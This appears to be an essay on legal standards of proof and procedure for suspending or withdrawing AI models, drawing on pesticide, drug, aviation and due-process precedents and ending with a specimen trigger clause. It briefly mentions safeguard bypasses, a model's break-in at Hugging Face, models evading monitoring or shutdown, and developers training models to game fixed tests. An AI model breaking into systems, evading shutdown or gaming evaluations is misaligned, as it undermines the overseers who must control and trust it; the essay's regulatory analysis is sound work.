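There is a good case for making developers prove more. They have the model, the records of its use and the staff who know it best, and courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to the side with better access to the facts. Putting the burden on developers also removes the advantage of not testing, since a company without test results would lose its case.

A developer required to disprove all catastrophic risk would always lose, because no practical number of tests can rule out a very rare failure. Officials could then choose which models to allow. A heavy burden of proof would also favour large companies, which can pay for years of testing.

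Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which obliges a party to supply evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is still balanced at the end. A statute could place the burden of production mainly on the developer and leave the burden of persuasion with the authority. The authority would have to start with a specific reason for concern, such as a verified bypass. The developer would then have to run a defined set of tests and hand over the results. If it refused, the authority could assume that the tests would have gone badly. If it complied, the authority would still have to persuade the decision-maker that the risk exceeded the threshold.

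When a company plans to publish a model's weights, it would be reasonable to put the burden of persuasion on the developer as well, because officials cannot correct a mistake after publication.

### Proxy grounds

Legislators can avoid forecasting harm by choosing a fact that is easier to prove and treating it as a sign of danger. The best-known American example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which prohibits the Food and Drug Administration from approving a food additive if appropriate tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals. Officials do not have to estimate how many people, if any, will fall ill.

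This makes the finding fairly simple but can produce strange results. *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) concerned two dyes that the agency wanted to allow under a matching clause for colourings because it considered the risk trivial. It estimated that one of them carried a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 19 billion. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the clause allowed no exception for tiny risks. In January 2025 the agency withdrew permission for the food dye Red No. 3 because the dye caused cancer in male rats, though the agency explained that the process responsible does not occur in people.

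The proxy also became stricter without any change in the law, because the clause covered more foods as laboratories learned to detect smaller traces of chemicals. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, so regulators had to make the judgement about risk that the clause had avoided. The clause also does not cover harms such as kidney damage, so regulators have always needed a general safety rule as well.

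For AI, the simplest proxy is the computing power a developer uses in training. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power as possibly the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves. They mainly have process rules in mind, where a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork.

The same proxy works badly as a ground for withdrawal because it includes large models with good safeguards and misses smaller ones with dangerous skills. The second error is probably becoming more common. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers increasingly improve models after initial training or by letting them use more computing power when they answer, and a threshold for initial training would miss both kinds of improvement.

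The error-cost rule gives the number of harmless models a proxy can include for each dangerous one before it does more harm than good. With the original illustrative figures, withdrawing one dangerous model avoids as much loss as withdrawing 100 harmless ones causes. If rivals would supply most of the same help, the break-even number falls to 20. A compute threshold might include more than 20 harmless models for each dangerous one, but nobody knows the real ratio.

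A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger than a threshold based on computing power, since a model that can break into hardened systems unaided is more worrying than one that took a lot of computing power to train. But it can be difficult to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, and the company needed expert assessments and several weeks to decide about Astra. A threshold based on a fixed test is clearer, but developers can train a model to do well or badly on the test.

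Proxies such as capability thresholds are best used to decide which models officials should examine. A statute could require officials to presume that a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, unless the developer shows otherwise. Legislators could justify an automatic ban based on a proxy in a few cases where later correction would be impossible, such as publishing the weights of a model with a well-verified ability to help make biological weapons.

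### Whether statistics alone can prove a ground

A compute threshold treats a model as dangerous because of the group it belongs to. Philosophers and lawyers have long doubted that this kind of evidence should be enough in court. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator at random, with no other evidence. The chance that he failed to pay is 50.1%, so he should lose under the preponderance standard. The same evidence would let the organisers win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

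Most people think the spectator should win, but it is hard to explain why, because a witness who was right 50.1% of the time would be no more reliable than the statistic. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact it is meant to prove. If a witness saw the man climb the fence, his climbing caused her testimony, but his failure to pay did not cause the ticket count to apply to him in particular.

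David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a related explanation in 2012. The witness's evidence is "sensitive", because she would probably not have accused the man if he had paid, whereas the statistic would have been almost the same either way. They thought sensitivity matters to the law because of incentives, not for its own sake. If courts relied on the statistic, buying a ticket would hardly change anyone's chance of losing in court, so people would have less reason to buy one.

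Thomson's argument concerns liability for past events. It cannot apply in the same form to a future attack, which has not yet caused any evidence. If the law required evidence caused by the harm itself, officials could never act on a forecast. They routinely do so for other products. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, though they had no evidence that any particular remaining aircraft would crash. The remaining aircraft shared a design with the two that crashed, and regulators did not accuse their owners of anything by grounding them.

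But a finding about future risk usually depends on facts about the present, and evidence of those facts can be individual. If a model writes working attack code in a test, the result is individual evidence because that model's own abilities produced the code, unlike a finding that most models of its size can write such code. All copies of a model have the same weights, so the failure rate in a large sample of its answers is good evidence about other copies under the same safeguards and conditions of use. That rate is a statistic, but unlike the ticket count at the rodeo, it describes the product that the order would cover.

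The argument about incentives applies equally to future risk. If a statute required the withdrawal of every model above a compute limit, a developer could avoid withdrawal by training a smaller model, but not by improving the safeguards on a large one. If withdrawal depended on the model's rate of dangerous failures, better safeguards would lower that rate and might keep the model on the market.

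Some grounds for withdrawing or restricting a model involve blame, and for those the objection to relying on statistics alone is as strong as it is in the rodeo case. If an authority knew that 60% of developers had failed to report serious incidents, it could not fairly fine a particular developer, or withdraw its model for concealment, on that figure alone. But it could use the figure to decide whose records to inspect.

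## Temporary suspension, final withdrawal and how an order ends

Early evidence about a dangerous model is usually weak, and an authority that waits for better evidence may act too late. If it acts at once and turns out to be wrong, the order does more harm the longer it lasts. Several older laws address this by letting officials suspend a product briefly on limited evidence but requiring more evidence to remove it permanently.

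### Three speeds in pesticide law

Section 6 of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, the main American pesticide statute, gives the EPA three ways to stop the sale of a product.

Cancellation is the slowest option and is permanent. The EPA must begin it whenever there is "a substantial question about the safety" of a pesticide, a test that the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court repeated in *Love v. Thomas*, 858 F.2d 1347. Cancellation takes at least several months if the manufacturer does not contest it and potentially several years if it does, according to CropLife's *EPA Issues Emergency Order to Stop Use of Pesticide DCPA*.

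The second is suspension, which the EPA can use to prevent an "imminent hazard" while the cancellation case continues. The manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, which must start within another five. After the evidence closes, the hearing officer has ten days to make a recommendation and the EPA has seven to decide, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. These steps take at most 27 days, plus the hearing.

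In an emergency, the EPA can suspend a pesticide before notifying the manufacturer, and the order stays in force during the later hearing. The order lapses after 90 days unless the EPA has issued a notice of intent to cancel, as Environmental Law Reporter (2011) explains.

That deadline only requires the EPA to start the full case, and the suspension can then last as long as the case does. If an AI statute copied this rule, an official could keep a model off the market for its whole commercial life by opening a case and taking years to finish it.

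The burden of proof also favours the EPA. Once the agency presents enough evidence of a hazard to support a finding if nobody rebuts it, the manufacturer must prove that the pesticide is safe, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976). Putting that burden on the manufacturer is easier to justify for a product that needed government permission than for a model that a developer could release freely.

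### How judges measure "imminent"

Judges decide whether a hazard is "imminent" by the harm likely to occur during the ordinary procedure, so a slower procedure makes more harms count as imminent. The statute also requires the EPA to consider the pesticide's costs and benefits, according to the D.C. Circuit's 1976 opinion (available on Leagle).

The EPA twice refused to suspend two insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin, before concluding that they were an imminent hazard. After the first refusal, the D.C. Circuit told it in 1972 to reconsider and warned against limiting "imminent hazard" to crises. The EPA refused again that December. In August 1974, a year into the cancellation hearings, it gave notice that it would suspend the insecticides because of evidence developed since the second refusal, according to vLex's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. E.P.A*. The court upheld the suspension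 in 1975 because the EPA had found a substantial likelihood of serious harm.

An AI authority should have the same freedom to revise its decisions when the evidence changes. A model that passed one review may look riskier after someone publishes a new way to bypass its safeguards.

An emergency order requires harm that is expected sooner than an ordinary suspension does. In *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979), a federal judge in Michigan considered an emergency order against the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, which the EPA had linked to miscarriages in Oregon. He asked whether serious harm was substantially likely during the few months that an ordinary suspension would take, rather than the year or two needed for cancellation. He upheld the order but wrote that he would not have issued it himself on the same information. An AI developer that challenged a short emergency order might likewise lose, even if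 the judge would not have issued the order.

### The emergency order against Dacthal

In August 2024, the EPA (2024) suspended the weedkiller DCPA, sold as Dacthal, in its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years. The main danger was to unborn babies, because DCPA can disturb thyroid hormones during pregnancy, and such changes are associated with low birth weight and impaired brain development.

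The agency also had to address the manufacturer's proposals for making the product safer. The EPA (2024) determined in its order that "no combination of practicable mitigations" would allow DCPA's use to continue without an imminent hazard. An order against an AI model could include a similar finding about filters and limits on access.

The emergency had developed slowly. The EPA asked the manufacturer, AMVAC, for a thyroid study in 2013 and received it in 2022. A sceptic could ask why the EPA couldn't wait a few more weeks for a hearing after waiting so long. Its best answer is that it spent part of that time trying milder measures. An authority should record when it learned of a danger and what it did next, so that it can answer such questions.

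No court tested the order in a fully contested case, because AMVAC gave up its registrations and the EPA cancelled them that October. Crowell's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024) notes that the Ninth Circuit faulted the agency's previous emergency order, issued against the weedkiller dinoseb in 1986. Farmers in the Pacific Northwest had complained that the EPA neglected the losses they would suffer without dinoseb.

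### Phenformin and the patients who still needed it

The equivalent power in drug law belongs to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who may not delegate it. In July 1977 Joseph Califano, who then held the corresponding post, used it against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. This appears to be the only time anyone has used the power.

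Califano considered how severe the harm would be, how likely it was to occur before the ordinary procedure ended, and what would happen to patients who lost the drug suddenly. He also considered whether the ordinary procedure would probably end in withdrawal and whether anything else could protect the public. Doctors who prescribed phenformin sued, but a federal court in Washington upheld his decision in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977).

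The question about the ordinary procedure prevents an official from suspending a product for months on evidence that would almost certainly fail at the final hearing. It is less useful when the purpose of the suspension is to find out what the evidence is.

Califano gave doctors about three months to move patients to other treatments, and a small number of patients could still get phenformin afterwards under special arrangements. The FDA completed the permanent withdrawal in late 1978.

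### Grounding the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Suspicion soon fell on software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault and let Boeing work on a repair.

That December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a repair, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA allowed the aircraft to keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

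China grounded the aircraft the next day, citing similarities between the crashes. The European Union followed on 12 March as a precaution, while the FAA maintained that it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA changed its position on 13 March, after better satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths and evidence from the wreckage also suggested that the crashes were similar.

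None of these regulators had established the cause of the second crash. China grounded the aircraft because the two crashes were similar, while the FAA wanted data that physically connected them. The FAA's earlier decision not to ground the aircraft is more troubling. In December it had a numerical forecast of further crashes, but it had no fixed risk threshold that would have triggered a grounding, and it acted only after the second crash.

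Returning the aircraft to service required much more evidence than grounding it. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had to change the software so that it compared two sensors and could not push the nose down repeatedly. Airlines had to separate certain wires, train pilots in simulators and test-fly each aircraft. European regulators approved the return in January 2021 with conditions of their own, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

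### How far these products resemble a model

Officials can remove one use of an airliner or a pesticide and keep the rest, because an airliner has few uses, such as carrying passengers and freight, and a pesticide's registration lists the crops and places where people may use it. Section 6 of the federal pesticide law requires the EPA to consider restricting a pesticide's uses as an alternative to cancelling it, and to weigh the effects on farming and food prices. A hosted model has far more uses, and its developer can separate them only roughly. For example, a filter that blocks attack code also blocks some of the work of defending computer systems.

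Developers can repair models much faster than Boeing could repair aircraft. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in about two and a half weeks. This speed is a strong reason for short orders, but a quick repair may not last because, unlike Boeing's new software, a filter has attackers looking for ways around it. The authority therefore needs to keep testing the model after it returns.

Suspending an AI model achieves less when customers can switch to a similar one, just as suspending a pesticide achieves less when farmers can switch to another with similar risks. But having alternatives also means the suspension disrupts customers less.

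The closest parallel to published weights is stock that a manufacturer has already sold. When the EPA suspended heptachlor and chlordane, it let people use up existing stocks. In the 1976 case, the D.C. Circuit told the EPA to reconsider that decision because the agency had not examined whether it could retrieve the stocks for disposal. Published weights, unlike drums of pesticide, cannot be collected.

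### When the hearing comes after the order

The US Constitution bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. Due process usually requires notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but the Supreme Court allows exceptions.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets the general test. The government had stopped a man's disability benefits without first holding a full hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedures would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those procedures. It ruled against him, partly because he could respond in writing beforehand and get a full hearing later.

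For a hosted model, the second factor favours at least a brief exchange with the developer. If the developer could show within 24 hours that a reported bypass had already stopped working, asking it first would prevent a mistake with little delay. The argument for acting first is stronger when criminals are already using the bypass, or when the developer could publish the weights that night.

In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FDIC's decision to suspend a bank president without a prior hearing after a grand jury charged him with making false statements to the agency. The government had an important interest in public confidence in banks, and the grand jury's independent finding gave some assurance that the suspension was not baseless. The law provided a hearing within 30 days of a request and a decision within another 60. The Court accepted that timetable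 but warned that a long enough delay could violate the Constitution.

An AI authority rarely has anything like a grand jury's charge, but a written finding from an independent laboratory could serve a similar purpose. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court let New York suspend a harness-racing trainer before a hearing because a test had found a drug in his horse, but held that he was entitled to a prompt hearing afterwards. A hearing held a month after a two-week suspension would be no use to him, or to a developer in the same position.

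These rights mostly protect the company that receives the order. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying a nursing home, and the Court held that the home's residents had no constitutional right to a hearing even though they might have to move. A hospital that depended on a suspended model would probably be in the same position, so a statute would have to protect it expressly.

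### The British shutdown proposal

In May 2026 British MPs proposed a power to shut down AI systems and the data centres that run them. The text is in Sobel (2026), in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" three things at once:

- someone or something had compromised an important computer network
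- an AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life

The proposal combines an observed event with a forecast. Because it requires all three conditions, it is narrower than a list in which any one ground is enough, which partly makes up for the low standard of proof. But the power would not cover an obedient model that explained how to make a biological weapon, because that could happen without a compromised network.

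The proposal also seems not to cover models still in development, because the AI system must be available to many people in Britain or to essential services. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, a campaign group that backed the proposal, suggested it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The proposal's wording gives little support for this.

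The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, but the order would have no time limit. Before a data centre could restart, it would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Later regulations would determine who decides whether it has met these conditions.

The text requires notice only after the action, and it attaches both notice and the right to go to court to a separate enforcement power, which the minister could use against operators suspected of breaking the rules. The court could then cancel the requirements or order compensation. An operator that obeyed a shutdown direction would apparently have to use judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision in court. Giving the clearer remedy to suspected rule-breakers was probably a drafting mistake. These protections are narrower than the right to advance notice and a High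 Court challenge that Computer Weekly described.

The government did not endorse the proposal and later resisted a similar amendment in the House of Lords, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. This is partly true, because the leading models run largely on computers abroad. Closing a British data centre might not stop the model and would cut off everyone else with systems there.

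Ministers chose a different approach. In October, Narayan (2026) announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. The government's own amendment followed a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that it would help the government learn how AI incidents occur. The powers include inspecting AI companies and requiring tests. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised them as very broad and poorly scrutinised. The Bill had not become law by the start of December.

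### Why the first order can rest on weaker evidence

A short order can be as hard to justify as a long one. Suppose that suspending a hosted model costs its users and developer $10 million a week, and that a working bypass would cause an expected loss of $30 million a week. Suspension is worthwhile only if the probability that the bypass works is more than one-third. Extending the order from one week to ten multiplies both figures by ten, so the threshold stays at one-third.

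Three things can change the answer. First, costs often rise with time, as customers run out of alternatives or cancel contracts. If customers can delay their work or use a rival for a week, the first week might cost only $3 million, and suspension would be worthwhile above a 10% chance.

The authority can also use a temporary suspension to gather evidence. A week of testing may establish whether the bypass works, so officials will know much more when they decide whether to continue it. A judge should ask for an explanation if the officials have learned nothing by then.

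Finally, some harm is irreversible. Suppose the developer plans to publish the weights, and publishing a dangerous model would cause an expected loss of $30 million a week for two years, or about $3.1 billion. Even if the model is only 20% likely to be dangerous, the expected loss is about $620 million, while delaying publication for two weeks to run a decisive test would cost $20 million.

These reasons support a low standard of proof for the first order and a higher one at each renewal. They also support a fixed expiry date, because otherwise an official can leave an order in place without meeting the higher standard.

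### Ending an order and limiting its damage

An order should specify from the start what would end it. Commerce lifted the June controls on Anthropic's models after talks, without having published a test for the company to pass. A better order would name the fault and the test result that would show it was fixed, for example fewer than one success in 1,000 attempts by independent testers using the reported bypass and reasonable variations on it. The authority would still need the power to add a condition if the tests revealed a second danger, but it should have to justify that condition as it did the original order.

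Officials should consider narrower measures first. If a way around the model's safeguards helps only with hacking, the developer may be able to block that subject within hours. If the filter fails, officials can limit access to vetted users, and then suspend the model. Trying these measures one after another can waste time, so officials shouldn't have to start with the filter if they already have evidence that it will fail.

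Hospitals, power companies and emergency services need separate treatment. Before an emergency, the authority could draw up a list of organisations that may use a suspended model through supervised accounts. Those organisations would also need a fallback, because a fault in the model might make even supervised use dangerous. The list would have to be short, since each account gives attackers another login to steal.

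Political misuse is harder to prevent because an official can choose whom to investigate. A statute could require the authority to run the same test on comparable models and publish the results, leaving out details that would help attackers. If five models failed and the authority suspended only the one whose developer had criticised the government, a judge would have evidence to examine. The statute could also require officials to disclose any contact with the White House or rival companies about the case. Making the agency pay compensation for a baseless order would discourage abuse, but an agency worried about its budget might then hesitate in a real emergency.

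### A specimen trigger clause

The following clause is an illustration. No legislature has proposed it, and its numbers are examples.

1. **First order.** The authority may suspend or restrict a model, including its internal use, for up to 14 days if it has reasonable grounds to believe that:
   - (a) the model entered a computer system without the owner's permission, or evaded monitoring or shutdown, outside a controlled test environment;
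   - (b) the model materially contributed to ten deaths or $100 million in damage; or
   - (c) the model adds more than a 1 in 1,000 chance, over the next year, of an event that kills at least 50 people. The authority must combine all types of danger and average over the plausible explanations of the evidence.
2. **Reasons.** The order must identify the ground and the evidence, explain why a narrower measure would not be enough, and state what the developer must show to end it.
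3. **Hearing.** An independent judge must hear the developer within five days of a request, and may change or cancel the order.
4. **Extension.** The judge may extend the order by 45 days if it is more likely than not that the added risk exceeds the threshold in 1(c). Each further extension, of up to 90 days, requires clear and convincing evidence and a new test of the model.
5. **Withdrawal.** The judge may order withdrawal only on clear and convincing evidence that the added risk exceeds the threshold and that no available repair or restriction would reduce it enough.
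6. **Lifting.** The order ends five working days after the developer passes the tests named in it, unless the judge finds the results unreliable.
7. **Essential services.** Listed organisations keep supervised access unless the authority shows that this access is itself dangerous.
8. **Publication of weights.** A developer must give 30 days' notice before publishing the weights of a model above a stated capability threshold. The authority may delay publication under paragraph 1. At any extension hearing, the developer must prove that the added risk is below the threshold.

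The events in 1(a) and 1(b) justify only the first 14 days. Keeping the model off the market for longer requires a finding about future risk, so an official cannot turn one minor incident into a permanent ban.

### Testing the clause

The clause works best when testing can settle the main doubt. In the earlier example, the bypass is 30% likely to work reliably, which puts the average yearly risk at about 1 in 330. The authority can issue the first order based on that average. The judge can then extend the order if tests show that the bypass works, while the model returns to use if they show that it fails.

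It works less well when testing cannot help. Suppose a model doubles attackers' chances of making a biological weapon, but nobody knows how many attackers there are. Experts think the added yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 2,000. The average is about 1 in 190, well above the threshold of 1 in 1,000, but the judge cannot find it *more likely than not* that the risk exceeds that threshold. The model returns after 14 days, with nothing more known about the risk. A legislature could let the judge use the average at the first extension too, but a company might then lose its product for almost two months because of a high estimate that is no more likely to be right than the low one.

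OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face would satisfy 1(a), even though it began as a test and involved internal use. But a model that keeps breaking into companies without endangering lives might never meet the threshold for an extension. A second threshold, based on economic damage, would partly close this gap.

Fable 5 shows a different weakness in the clause. The clause would have required Commerce to identify the danger and defend its estimate of the added risk within days, but an official could still avoid this by using export law. The clause therefore needs a rule that no other statute may be used to make a model unavailable to the general public because of its capabilities. This rule would be harder to avoid if it depended on the order's effect rather than the government's stated reason.

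The clause also does not prevent a series of 14-day orders, each based on slightly different facts. Limiting these orders to a total of 28 days in any year, unless a judge approves more, would stop this. The limit would have an exception for a new event under 1(a) or 1(b).

The test of added risk leaves a loophole when several models are equally dangerous, because each may fall below the threshold when assessed alone. The authority should be able to assess them as a group and apply the same order to each. That would still leave out equivalent models whose weights are already public or whose developers are beyond the authority's reach.

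Paragraph 8 helps only if the developer gives notice and obeys the law. It cannot stop a thief from leaking the weights or a foreign company from publishing them. Once the weights are public, the authority would have to protect possible targets instead, for example by helping hospitals repair vulnerable software or tightening checks on who can order synthetic DNA.
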